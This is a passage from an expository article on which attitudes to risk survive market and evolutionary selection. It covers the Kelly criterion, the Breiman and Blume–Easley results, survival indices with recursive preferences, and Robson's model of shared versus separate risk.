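| Stake | Risk aversion γ that leads to it | Long-run growth per round | Average fortune after 100 rounds | Median fortune after 100 rounds |
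|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.5% | 720 | 450 |
| 20% | 1 | 2.0% | 5,050 | 750 |
| 40% | 0.48 | −0.2% | 220,000 | 78 |
| 100% | 0 | ruin | 8.3 billion | 0 |

The gambler who stakes everything has by far the highest expected wealth, but has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds, because all ten tosses must land heads. At any stake above about 39%, wealth shrinks towards zero even though every bet is favourable.

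Staking too little does less harm. Half the Kelly stake gives three quarters of the growth, while double the Kelly stake gives none.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, was trying to explain what the rate at which a noisy line carries information means. He imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private line while bets are still open, although the line sometimes reports the wrong winner. The fastest rate at which the gambler's fortune can grow equals the line's transmission rate, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined it. If the teams are evenly matched and the line is wrong 40% of the time, it carries 0.029 bits a game, so the fortune can grow by at most 0.029 doublings a game, or 2%, as in the table.

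Kelly proved that a gambler who stakes this best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get and stay ahead of any gambler who stakes a different fixed fraction. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, and he assumed nothing about how the gambler values money.

Kelly also described a case in which his rule loses. Suppose a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. If he puts the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return, as a risk-neutral gambler would, then with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides it differently. So the Kelly rule wins only if gamblers reinvest what they win.

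Kelly's proof covered only rivals who always stake the same fraction. In 1961 Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed rivals to change their stakes however they liked in response to past results. He proved that the Kelly rule is still best in two ways:

- As the target gets very large, the Kelly gambler's expected time to reach it becomes shorter than that of anyone whose strategy really differs. For any target, the Kelly gambler takes at most a fixed number of rounds longer on average than any rival.
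- If a rival's stakes don't approach the Kelly stakes over time, the ratio of the Kelly gambler's fortune to the rival's grows without limit.

His proof also shows that the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's never exceeds its starting value. If the two start with equal fortunes, the chance that the rival is ever ten times as rich as the Kelly gambler is therefore at most one in ten.

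But the Kelly gambler can be behind for a long time. A gambler who stakes 30% has a 60% chance of being ahead of the Kelly gambler after one toss. Against a gambler who stakes 10%, the Kelly gambler has about a 70% chance of being ahead after 100 tosses and a 94% chance after 1,000.

The theorems also have little bearing on gamblers who want to reach a particular sum and stop. Breiman conjectured that the quickest way to reach the sum is to make Kelly bets until the fortune passes some threshold, then try to win the rest in a single round. Hayes (2011) gives a counterexample in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*.

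Daniel Bernoulli introduced logarithmic utility in about 1730. Thorp (1975) writes in *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* that only the theorems of Kelly and Breiman clearly distinguished it from other utility functions as a guide to investing. Thorp (2006) recalls that Shannon showed him Kelly's paper in 1960, shortly after Thorp had worked out the mathematics of counting cards at blackjack, and that he then used Kelly's rule in actual play.

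### How people bet on the coin

Few people follow the Kelly rule unprompted, even when they know the odds. In 2016, Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey reported an experiment with 61 people, mostly economics and finance students, with some young finance professionals. Each started with $25 and had half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They knew it landed heads 60% of the time and that they would keep what they had at the end, up to a maximum that turned out to be $250.

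Players had time for about 300 tosses. Someone who staked 20% of their money every time would typically have reached the $250 maximum after about 115. Haghani and Dewey calculated that about 95% of players would reach the maximum if they staked any constant fraction between 10% and 20%. Only 21% of the actual players reached it, while 28% lost everything. The average payout was $91. Eighteen players staked all their money on a single toss, and about two thirds of all players bet on tails at some point.

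Attitudes to risk cannot explain these results. Betting on tails at even money is a mistake whatever a person's risk aversion. Because payouts were capped, even players who cared only about their average payout had reason to bet cautiously. The experiment reveals little about preferences, but it shows that people with similar training who know the same odds make very different bets. If the players had been betting their whole fortunes, selection would have removed more than a quarter of them in half an hour.

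### When investors set the prices

A gambler at a casino faces fixed odds, whereas investors' own trades determine the prices they pay. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that a version of Kelly's result still holds. Suppose every investor saves the same fraction of their wealth and divides the savings among claims that each pay if one particular event happens. Write $p_s$ for the true probability of event s, and $\alpha_s^A$ for the fraction of savings that investor A puts into claims on it. Everyone who buys a claim gets the same return on it, so prices cancel out when we compare two investors:

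$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T^A}{W_T^B} \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{\alpha_s^A}{\alpha_s^B}$$

This is largest when A's fractions equal the true probabilities. Otherwise, A falls behind an investor whose fractions do equal them, by the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to A's *portfolio*. In the theorem for complete markets, the same formula measured the error in a trader's beliefs. The investor whose portfolio is closest to the true probabilities takes over the market.

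An investor with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs holds this portfolio. This is the same rule Kelly found for the coin, because putting 60% of wealth on heads and 40% on tails leaves a net stake of 20% on heads after the 40% on each side cancels out.

The table shows how investors with different attitudes to risk do in an economy where an investor with logarithmic utility already owns nearly everything. The harvest is 2 in a good year and 1 in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. Everyone knows these odds, saves the same fraction and plans one year ahead.

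| Risk aversion γ | Share of savings in claims on a good harvest | Falls behind each year by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | everything, in the first bad year |
| 0.5 | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 41% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 37% | 3.3% |
| unlimited | 33% | 5.9% |

An investor with unlimited risk aversion arranges to have the same wealth after either harvest, and falls behind no faster than one with γ = 0.5. Too much caution again does less harm than too little, but every investor in the table except the one with γ = 1 eventually vanishes.

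Investors who don't have logarithmic utility can lose the market even if their beliefs are accurate. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility wrongly puts the chance of a good harvest at 45%. Their portfolio is still closer to the true odds than that of an investor who knows the odds and has γ = 2. If these are the only two investors, the one with the false belief takes over the market. Blume and Easley conclude that investors who follow rational rules can lose the market to others whose rules are inconsistent with rationality.

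Attitudes to risk matter in this example because the harvest varies and someone has to bear that shared risk. If every harvest were the same size, prices could match the true odds, and each investor who knew those odds would buy the same amount of consumption for every event. These investors' shares of wealth would then stay constant, whatever their risk aversion.

The result also depends on equal savings rates. A log investor with correct beliefs is sure to win only if nobody else saves more, and investors may well save at different rates when they choose for themselves.

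### Assets that pay in many events

Real shares pay something in many events, and there are usually fewer assets than events. Blume and Easley credit Sandroni with the point that log investors with correct beliefs have an advantage even in such incomplete markets. Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé developed a related approach, evolutionary finance, which leaves out utility and studies which investment rules gain wealth from the others.

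The winning rule is to divide wealth among assets in proportion to the share of all payoffs each is expected to provide, regardless of price. Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues (2002), in *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies*, proved that an investor who follows this rule eventually owns everything, unless the rule comes to coincide with the market portfolio, which contains every asset in proportion to its market value. An investor who holds the market portfolio always keeps the same share of total wealth. In their model, everyone reinvests all their wealth, nobody can sell assets they don't own, and each asset lasts for one period.

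The reason that other rules fail is easiest to see once followers of the winning rule own nearly everything. Asset k then makes up a fraction $\lambda_k^*$ of the market's value, which equals its expected share of all payoffs. Suppose a rival puts a fraction $\lambda_k$ of their wealth into it. If $R_k$ is the asset's actual share of payoffs this period, the rival's wealth share is multiplied by

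$$\sum_k R_k\,\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k^*}$$

Since $R_k$ averages $\lambda_k^*$, this factor averages 1. A factor that averages 1 but varies has a negative expected logarithm, so the rival's share shrinks in the long run.

For example, suppose a share pays 3 in good years and 1 in bad years, which are equally likely, and a bond always pays 1. The share provides 75% of payoffs in good years and 50% in bad ones, so the rule puts 62.5% of wealth into it. A rival splits their wealth equally between the two. If the rival owns nearly everything, an investor who follows the rule gains share of total wealth by about 5.9% a year on average. Once the follower owns nearly everything, the rival's share of wealth shrinks by only about 0.2% a year. The follower therefore gains fastest at the start, when they can buy the shares the rival has left too cheap.

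Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2004), in *Survival of the Fittest on Wall Street*, found a similar pattern when they simulated a market using actual dividends from companies in the Dow Jones index. The rule competed with several others, including an equal split between all stocks and a portfolio designed for maximum growth. When it started with 0.1% of the market, its share doubled within 4 periods and grew tenfold within 50. When all the rules started with equal shares of the market, its share doubled in 8 periods, took another 50 to double again, and eventually reached 100%.

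The growth-maximising portfolio lost because it was the best choice only if investors' purchases did not affect returns. It also kept fixed weights, so the simulation does not show that a log investor who responds to current prices would lose. Shares that last many periods are harder to analyse than Amir and colleagues' one-period assets. For such shares, theorists had proved only that no small newcomer could displace the rule once it held the whole market.

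### Fixed portfolios against optimisers

The winning rule requires an investor to know the expected payoffs, but a rough approximation may be enough to survive. Harry Markowitz, who originated the method of choosing portfolios by weighing expected return against variance, said he had split his own retirement savings equally between bonds and shares. Bottazzi and Giachini (2020), in *Selection in incomplete markets and the CAPM portfolio rule*, asked whether simple rules like this equal split have an advantage in competition.

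In their model, two investors trade a safe asset and a risky one. A mean-variance investor knows the true odds and chooses the best portfolio by Markowitz's method. The other investor keeps a fixed fraction of their wealth in each asset. If these fractions match expected payoffs, the mean-variance investor never takes over the market. A mean-variance investor with low risk aversion vanishes from the market, but one with high enough risk aversion ends up holding the same portfolio as the fixed-fraction investor, and both survive.

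When a mean-variance investor competes with an investor who holds some other fixed portfolio, either may take over, both may survive, or the outcome may depend on luck. To compare the two, Bottazzi and Giachini calculate the fixed-portfolio investor's "effective" risk aversion. This is the risk aversion an observer would infer from the portfolio and current prices, assuming its owner was also a mean-variance investor. Higher effective risk aversion generally helps an investor survive, partly because an investor who puts more into the safe asset makes it more expensive, which pushes the other investor towards the risky asset.

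In one example, the safe asset pays 1 and the risky one pays between 0 and 10, with an average of 1.93. The winning rule puts 46.5% of wealth into the safe asset. An equal split is close enough to this that a mean-variance investor is not certain to take over. But an investor with a fixed portfolio of mostly the risky asset can lose everything to a mean-variance investor with low risk aversion.

Bottazzi and Giachini's mean-variance investor dislikes variance in the *amount* of money, whereas γ describes attitudes to proportional gains and losses. The two measures of risk aversion are not comparable, so these results do not imply that an investor with γ above 1 beats one with logarithmic utility. They do fit the pattern in the coin and harvest examples, where taking too much risk is usually worse than taking too little.

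### Winning and wanting

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that these theorems do not give investors a reason to maximise the logarithm of wealth. He accepted that a Kelly investor will almost surely end up ahead of anyone who invests differently, but denied that this makes the Kelly rule best for people with other preferences, however long they invest. He repeated the argument in a 1979 paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable.

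The 60% coin shows what he meant. A gambler with γ = 2 prefers to stake about 10%. To this gambler, 100 rounds at that stake are worth as much as having their starting wealth multiplied by 2.8 for certain. But 100 rounds at the Kelly stake of 20% are worth exactly as much as not playing, because the possible losses offset the likely gains. The Kelly stake would probably make the gambler richer, but it has an 18% chance of leaving them with less than they started with, compared with 6% at the lower stake.

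More rounds do not change this comparison. Over 1,000 rounds, the Kelly stake would very probably leave the gambler richer, but given their preferences, they would still be right to turn it down. Kelly accepted that if a game ends after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler minds going broke.

Samuelson's argument is about what people should do given what they want, whereas selection depends only on what happens to their money. If some gamblers stake 10% and others 20%, and all of them reinvest everything, those who stake 20% eventually hold nearly all the wealth, even though neither group has made a mistake. So even if Kelly gamblers held most of the money, it would not follow that other people ought to copy them.

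The observer also could not conclude that the winners have logarithmic utility. A gambler with γ = 2 who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 69% of the time stakes 20% too, and does just as well.

Ergodicity economics, the programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, uses the same mathematics to explain how people choose, proposing that they maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. If gains multiply, as when a gambler reinvests, this means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If gains add up, as when Kelly's gambler bets a fixed dollar a week, it means maximising the average gain. People's attitudes to risk should therefore depend on how their gains accumulate, and the theory does not need to give each person a utility function.

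Samuelson's objection also applies to ergodicity economics. If two people know the same odds and can both reinvest, the theory implies that both should choose the same stake, even if one minds losses much more than the other. Expected utility theory can describe both people without assuming that either cares about growth over an unlimited number of rounds. To be a theory of what people should want, ergodicity economics therefore needs a further argument for why everyone should value growth above all else. But it does use the right quantity to explain which fortunes last when everyone reinvests, since the growth rate that Peters calculates is the one in Kelly's and Breiman's theorems.

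In an experiment in Copenhagen, David Meder and colleagues tested whether people actually choose this way. Participants chose between gambles on two occasions, once when gains added up and once when they multiplied. They were closer to risk neutrality when gains added up and closer to logarithmic utility when gains multiplied, as Peters's theory predicts. But the experiment had fewer than twenty participants and could not show whether people care about growth itself or had just learned which choices paid off in each setting.

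## Which attitude to risk survives when agents choose how much to save?

The theorem that attitudes to risk don't affect who survives applies to traders who choose how much to save. Their saving makes up for what their portfolios lose. Log investors win when traders don't have that choice, so the two results are consistent.

Suppose that, in the economy where the harvest is 2 or 1 with equal probability, everyone lives for ever and has the same discount rate, and a log investor owns nearly everything. The log investor then consumes twice as much in a good year as in a bad one. An investor with γ = 2 consumes in proportion to the square root of the harvest, which is only 41% more in a good year. If this more cautious investor's share of consumption is 1% in bad years, it is 0.71% in good years, and it will still be moving between these two values centuries later. On average, the cautious investor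 earns less on their portfolio than the log investor does, but saves enough extra to make up the difference.

This balance fails if the economy keeps growing. An investor with a high γ prefers steady consumption over time, so if they expect to be richer later, they consume more now and save too little to keep up.

### The survival index

*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) derives a survival index that depends on risk aversion as well as patience and accuracy of beliefs. In its model, some investors are wrong about the economy's average growth rate, and only the investor with the lowest index survives. *Financial Markets Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Agents* (Cvitanić, Jouini and colleagues, 2011) studies investors who differ in risk aversion, patience and beliefs. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) proves a more general version,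 and the derivation below is a simple case of that result.

Let total output D fluctuate around an average growth rate μ with volatility σ. Trader i has discount rate $\rho_i$ and risk aversion $\gamma_i$, and believes that the average growth rate is $\mu_i$. With complete markets, each trader buys consumption for every future event until its value to them matches its price:

$$e^{-\rho_i t}\,Z_i(t)\,c_i(t)^{-\gamma_i} = k_i\,M(t)$$

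Here M is the initial price of a unit of consumption at time t in the events that actually happen, divided by the true probability of those events. $Z_i$ is the probability trader i assigned to those events, divided by the same true probability, and $k_i$ is a constant that depends on initial wealth.

If trader i consumed the whole output, the price would be $M_i(t) = e^{-\rho_i t} Z_i(t) D(t)^{-\gamma_i}$, apart from a constant. The trader's actual share of consumption therefore depends on how this price compares with the real one:

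$$\frac{c_i(t)}{D(t)} = \left(\frac{M_i(t)}{k_i\,M(t)}\right)^{1/\gamma_i}$$

In the long run $M_i$ falls at a steady average rate, which is the survival index:

$$\kappa_i = \rho_i + \gamma_i\left(\mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

The middle term is γ times the long-run growth rate of the economy. The last term is half the square of the error in the trader's belief, with the error measured in standard deviations of yearly growth. It is the relative entropy from the theorem for bounded economies, calculated for this kind of growth.

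No trader can consume more than the total, so in the long run M falls no faster than the slowest-falling $M_i$, which belongs to the trader with the lowest index. Every other trader's $M_i$ falls faster than M, so their share of consumption goes to zero. Once the trader with the lowest index owns nearly everything, a losing trader's share shrinks at an average rate equal to the gap between the two traders' indices, divided by the loser's γ.

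### What growth does to patience

The table compares three traders with correct beliefs. Its last column shows how fast each trader's consumption grows once trader C owns nearly everything in an economy that grows by 2% a year.

| Trader | Discount rate ρ | Risk aversion γ | Index with no growth | Index at 2% growth | Yearly growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1% |
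| B | 3% | 1 | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| C | 3% | 0.5 | 3% | 4% | 2% |

Without growth, the most patient trader, A, wins. At 2% growth, A has the highest index and C wins.

This happens through the interest rate. Without risk, the interest rate in an economy that one trader dominates equals that trader's survival index, because at that rate the trader is content to let consumption grow with output. If A owned nearly everything, the interest rate would be 7%. C's consumption would then grow by 8% a year, because C is much more willing to postpone consumption for such a return. As C takes over, the interest rate falls to 4%. At that rate A's consumption grows by only 1% a year, so A's share of total consumption halves about every 70 years.

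At 2% growth, raising γ by one puts a trader at the same disadvantage as raising the discount rate by two percentage points. A would beat C only if the economy grew by less than 0.8% a year.

The effects of a period of growth also last a long time. Suppose A and C are the only traders and start with equal consumption. After 300 years of 2% growth, A consumes about 3% of output. If growth then stops for good, A gains on C but needs another 450 years to return to half of output. The recovery takes longer than the decline because C led by 3 points of index during the growth period, while A leads by only 2 points afterwards.

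Volatility can remove or reverse the effect of γ, because the index uses the long-run growth rate, which volatility lowers. If average growth is 2% and volatility is 20%, long-run growth is zero and γ has no effect. If volatility is 30% instead, the economy shrinks by 2.5% a year in the long run, and a high γ becomes an advantage because it makes traders resist the fall in their consumption.

Blume and Easley point out that the same analysis applies to an economy with no uncertainty, so it is misleading to interpret γ here as risk aversion. γ affects survival because it determines how traders weigh consumption at different dates. In the standard model, then, growth selects for people who don't mind waiting for a much larger income, not for boldness as such, though the model assumes that these people are also bold.

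People may also care about how their consumption compares with other people's. In Muraviev's model, traders judge their consumption against a standard of living that follows the economy's past output. If h is the strength of this habit, γ in the growth term of the index becomes

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,h$$

With h = 0.5, a trader with γ = 3 has the growth term of a trader with γ = 2. With h = 1, all traders have the same growth term as a log investor, and with h above 1 the order reverses. With h = 1.5 and 2% growth, A's index would be 1% and C's 5.5%, so A would win. A cautious trader who hates falling behind a rising standard has a strong reason to save to keep up with it.

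### How fast the losers vanish

Yan found that if preferences vary even slightly between investors, one whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can dominate the market. If output has a volatility of 3%, C can misjudge the growth rate by up to 0.73 percentage points and still outlast A. For example, C could expect growth of 2.7% or 1.3%, when it is really 2%, and eventually hold all the wealth, even though A knows the true rate. Even a log investor competing with one whose γ is 1.1 can be wrong by nearly 0.2 points and still outlast them.

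If preferences are identical, investors with incorrect beliefs do vanish, but Yan concluded from his calibrations that the process is "excessively slow". The next table uses the index to estimate how long it takes for the typical ratio of a mistaken investor's consumption to an accurate investor's to fall tenfold, assuming a volatility of 3%.

| Error in the believed growth rate | Added to the index | Years if both have γ = 1 | Years if both have γ = 3 |
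|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 0.35 points | 660 | 2,000 |
| 0.5 points | 1.4 points | 170 | 500 |
| 1 point | 5.6 points | 41 | 120 |

Competition takes longer to separate accurate investors from mistaken ones when they are cautious, because they bet less on their opinions. Weak evidence also slows the process, since mistaken investors can't lose wealth to others much faster than events reveal their mistake. With a volatility of 3%, an error of half a percentage point takes about 144 years of data to reach two standard errors.

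Selection is much faster if investors can be wrong about many things at once. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, calibrated a model with many assets. An investor who misjudged expected returns by 20% lost almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years, or about 12% a year. The formula suggests that this happens because the squared errors add up if the risks are independent. With logarithmic utility, an error of a tenth of a standard deviation in one growth rate costs 0.5% a year, so 24 such errors cost 12%. Yan's slow market therefore describes disagreement about the whole economy better than it describes people picking individual shares.

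It can also be hard to rank investors by accuracy when they learn. In Muraviev's model, growth drifts, and a public signal carries some information about the drift. In one example, the signal's true correlation with the drift is 0.5. An investor who thinks it is 0.9 reacts too strongly and loses to one who thinks the signal is pure noise.

### Caution that grows with wealth

All these results assume that γ stays the same however rich a trader becomes. Kogan and colleagues dropped this assumption for two traders with the same preferences but different beliefs. They proved that the trader with more accurate beliefs still wins if total resources are bounded or if relative risk aversion stays below some limit. If relative risk aversion can rise without limit in a growing economy, the trader with less accurate beliefs may survive.

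If one trader stays more accurate than the other, the ratio of their marginal utilities diverges, as in the theorem for bounded economies. But if the traders are very risk-averse, a small change in consumption changes marginal utility a lot, so the ratio can be huge even when they consume nearly equal amounts.

For example, suppose each unit of consumption lowers the value of the next by 5%, however rich a trader already is. Two traders start by sharing an output of 100 equally, output grows by 2% a year, and one trader's mistaken beliefs add a percentage point to that trader's index. The accurate trader's lead typically grows by 0.2 units of consumption a year. After 50 years the lead is 10 units out of 269, so the accurate trader consumes about 52% of output. The lead keeps growing, but output grows faster, so the accurate trader's share is down to 50.4% after 200 years.

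This example requires extreme preferences. By year 200 each trader's relative risk aversion is about 130, and a person that cautious would pay a very high price to avoid the risk of losing even a small share of their wealth. The result therefore shows more about how far the theorem extends than about how actual investors fare.

Kogan and colleagues also found that a trader whose share of consumption vanishes can still influence prices. Prices depend on how the survivor's marginal utility varies between events. If the survivor's relative risk aversion is 130, a 0.1% change in their consumption changes the value of an extra unit to them by about 13%. A trader with a negligible share can cause such changes if that share fluctuates enough. Conversely, a trader can keep a non-negligible share of consumption but have no lasting influence on prices. When relative risk aversion is bounded, a vanishing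 trader who differs from the survivor only in having inaccurate beliefs has no long-run effect on the prices of claims to single events.

### Separating risk aversion from saving

In an earlier model (2006), Kogan and colleagues let traders consume only at the end, so nobody had to decide how much to save. Traders with wrong beliefs could survive there even with constant relative risk aversion. This suggests that the usual success of accurate traders depends on a close link between how people invest and how they save.

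In the standard model, willingness to shift consumption over time, ψ, must equal 1/γ, where γ is risk aversion. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, working paper 2011, published 2020) removes this restriction by using Epstein–Zin preferences, which allow ψ and γ to vary separately. Its two traders have the same preferences but different fixed beliefs about growth.

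To see who survives, he looked at what happens when one trader owns almost everything and sets the prices. If the other trader's wealth then grows faster, that trader cannot vanish. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture about his paper, splits the difference in growth into three parts. Suppose the accurate trader owns nearly everything, and write δ for the optimist's error in standard deviations. The optimist's wealth gains on the accurate trader's at the yearly rate

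$$\delta\sigma \;-\; \left(\frac{\delta\sigma}{\gamma}+\frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma^2}\right) \;+\; (\psi-1)\left(\delta\sigma+\frac{\delta^2}{2\gamma}\right)$$

The optimist invests more in the risky asset, so the first term is the extra risk premium they earn. The second is the growth they lose because their wealth fluctuates more. The last comes from saving, because the optimist expects a higher return on their wealth and so saves more if ψ is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

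The table gives the size of each part for an optimist who overestimates growth by 0.6 percentage points, when γ is 5 and output volatility is 3%.

| | ψ = 0.2 (standard model) | ψ = 1 | ψ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra risk premium | +0.6% | +0.6% | +0.6% |
| Loss from volatility | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Saving | −0.8% | 0 | +0.5% |
| Optimist's gain a year when the accurate trader owns nearly everything | −0.4% | +0.4% | +0.9% |
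| Accurate trader's gain a year when the optimist owns nearly everything | +0.4% | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| Who survives | accurate trader only | both | both |

In the standard model, the optimist's portfolio grows faster than the accurate trader's, but the optimist vanishes because they spend too much of the return they expect. If traders this cautious were more willing to postpone consumption, both would survive, because whichever became poor would start to gain on the other.

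Survival also depends on the size of the mistake. At ψ = 1, an optimist who overestimates growth by less than 0.4 points drives out the accurate trader. Both survive if the error is between 0.4 and 3.6 points, and only a larger error drives out the optimist. A trader with γ = 5 takes much less risk than the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow fastest, so some optimism brings their portfolio closer to it.

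Both traders can survive only if γ is greater than 1/ψ. People with such preferences would rather learn early how much they will be able to consume, even if they cannot act on the news. If γ is less than 1/ψ, whichever trader is poorer can fall further behind, and one of them ends up with everything by luck. A pessimist can also survive if ψ is high enough and γ is not too high, because a pessimist can bet against output, expect a high return on the bet and so save more.

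Borovička argues that coexistence is realistic because it occurs for values of γ and ψ that asset-pricing researchers consider plausible. But many of these researchers use such preferences because they help models fit observed returns, which is only indirect evidence about what people want. He also assumes that traders never revise their beliefs, which is less of a problem when their errors are small. With a volatility of 3%, an optimist who is wrong by 0.6 percentage points could watch the economy for a century before the data clearly contradicted them.

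### Portfolios as effective beliefs

Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, reached similar conclusions with a method that works for any number of traders. He described each trader by an effective discount factor and effective beliefs, which are those a log investor would need to make the same choices. The effective discount factor describes how much the trader saves, and the effective beliefs describe the trader's portfolio. The trader's chances of survival depend on how large the effective discount factor is and how close the effective beliefs are to the truth.

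In the harvest economy with equal savings rates and a dominant log investor, someone with γ = 2 who knows the odds puts 41% of their savings into claims on a good harvest. A log investor would do the same if they thought the chance of a good harvest was 41%, so the γ = 2 investor's effective belief is wrong even though they know the odds. If they mistakenly thought the chance was two thirds, their optimism would cancel their caution, and they would put in exactly 50% and keep up with the log investor.

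An accurate trader whose γ is not 1 always loses something in this way. An inaccurate trader's mistakes may help or hurt. Dindo found economies in which an accurate trader vanishes even though everyone has the same preferences. If ψ is 1, γ is above 1 and the economy's total resources are risky, a moderate optimist can take over. A stronger optimist and the accurate trader can both survive, because each has the more accurate effective beliefs at the prices the other sets. If γ is below 1, luck can decide whether a pessimist or an accurate trader wins.

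In the standard model, where ψ is 1/γ, these effects of preferences on portfolios cancel their effects on saving. Dindo showed that changing one trader's preferences slightly away from this condition is enough for a mistaken trader to survive. His examples also hold under small changes in beliefs, attitudes to risk and growth. So the theorem that traders with accurate beliefs win when everyone has the same preferences relies on an assumption that economists make mainly for convenience.

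The same framework helps explain a 2015 model by Easley and Yang, in which an investor who is especially averse to losses competes with one who has Epstein–Zin preferences. The loss-averse investor's portfolio is further from the Kelly rule, so according to Dindo, this investor survives only by saving more than the other.

### Markets with very many traders

Attitudes to risk can also matter in an economy that does not grow, if it has enough traders. In *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, an early draft of his paper on large economies, Massari (2014) considered a market with a continuum of traders. For any possible set of odds, some of these traders hold beliefs arbitrarily close to it.

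In his main example, all traders have the same discount rate and γ, and bet repeatedly on an event with two outcomes. Half of them are skilled. They consider every probability equally likely at the start and learn by Bayes' rule. Each of the others is certain of one probability and never learns, but between them they cover every possibility. The result depends on γ:

- If γ is below 1, the skilled traders vanish as a group.
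- If γ is 1, both groups survive.
- If γ is above 1, the skilled traders dominate.

The two groups have the same beliefs on average, so as groups they invest in the same way. But most of the stubborn traders think that prices are wrong and expect to profit from them. With γ below 1, this makes them save more than the skilled traders, and with γ above 1 it makes them save less. After t rounds, the ratio of the skilled group's consumption to the other group's is roughly proportional to

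$$t^{\,\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)}$$

Over 10,000 rounds, this falls about a hundredfold with γ = 0.5 and rises about tenfold with γ = 2. Both changes are much slower than those from a fixed gap in survival index.

When the stubborn traders win and the true odds are themselves a matter of chance, no one can tell in advance which of them will survive. The survivors are those whose fixed opinion happens to match the record, and nearly all the others lose almost everything. Prices still come to reflect accurate beliefs, because the traders who turned out to be right end up with the wealth.

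No real market has infinitely many traders. With a finite number, one of the stubborn traders eventually gets clearly ahead of the rest. Little disagreement then remains, and the extra saving stops before it can reduce the other group's share to zero. Massari argues that his model is still a good approximation when many investors follow similar strategies and have not traded long enough to reveal which is best.

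## When does selection favour risk neutrality, and when caution?

Like Massari's stubborn traders, a type whose members inherit a risky habit can become more common as a group even if the habit kills many of them, provided that they do not all fail at the same time.

### Separate luck and shared luck

Suppose everyone of one type takes a gamble with equal chances of one offspring or four. Everyone of another type is certain to have 2.2 offspring, averaged over many births. Each child has one parent and inherits that parent's type, and parents die after reproducing.

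If each gambler's luck is separate, about half of a large population of gamblers will have four offspring each and the other half will have one, so their number multiplies by 2.5 every generation. If the two types start out equally numerous, gamblers outnumber the cautious by about 600 to 1 after 50 generations.

Now suppose the weather decides the outcome for all gamblers at once. A good generation and a bad one together multiply their numbers by four, so the long-run factor is only 2 a generation. After 50 generations, a typical population of gamblers is less than 1% of the size of the cautious population. The gamblers have a 16% chance of being ahead by then, and a 3% chance after 200 generations.

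Biologists have known about this effect since at least 1969, when Richard Lewontin and Daniel Cohen pointed out that in a randomly varying environment, a population's expected size can grow without limit while its chance of extinction approaches certainty.

Most real risks are partly shared. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out which type wins in general, and his later survey, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001), gives the rule. Selection favours the type with the highest

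$$\sum_s \pi_s \,\ln\!\Big(\sum_k q_k^{s}\;\psi(x_k^{s})\Big)$$

Here $\pi_s$ is the chance of environment s, $q_k^s$ is the chance that a member gets resources $x_k^s$ in that environment, and ψ(x) is the expected number of offspring from resources x. The inner sum is the average number of offspring among members who live through the same environment, so their separate risks matter only through that average. The outer sum averages the logarithms of these averages over environments, which penalises shared risk as the Kelly rule does.

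The next table applies the rule to the gamble between one and four offspring. Good and bad years are equally likely, and the average is always 2.5.

| Chance of four offspring in a good year | Chance in a bad year | Long-run factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 75% | 25% | 2.38 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.19 |
| 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

The gamble loses to a sure 2.2 only if the chance of success swings between about 10% and 90%. The bolder type still wins under moderate shared risk if its average is clearly higher.

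Selection can even favour a gamble whose possible outcomes are both worse. Suppose one gamble gives everyone the same result, either one or four offspring with equal odds. Its long-run growth factor is 2.0. Another gives an average of 0.9 or 3.9 offspring, also with equal odds, but each individual's luck is separate. Its long-run growth factor is 2.4, so selection favours it, although someone who cared only about their own number of offspring would choose the first. Robson pointed out in 1996 that such choices are incompatible with expected utility theory.

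### What the rule leaves open

Risk neutrality here concerns offspring, and an animal can be neutral about offspring but cautious about food. Suppose its number of offspring is the square root of the food it finds. A gamble with equal chances of 1 and 9 units of food yields an average of 5 units and 2 offspring, while a sure 4.5 units yields 2.12 offspring. Selection then favours the sure amount, even when each animal's luck is independent of the others'. Caution about food or money is therefore weak evidence that our ancestors faced shared risks.

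Separate risks also average out only in large populations. If a gamble is equally likely to give no offspring or five, the average is 2.5, but a single founder's line has a 52% chance of dying out. With ten founders, the chance that all their lines die out is about one in 700. Robson therefore states his result for separate risks only for populations that do not go extinct.

In *Evolved Preferences*, Hanson also suggested that Robson's result might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, ecological collapse or a plague. This is possible, but there are other explanations. For example, a war may be worse for each victim than an accident because it can destroy the neighbours and institutions that person would need to recover.

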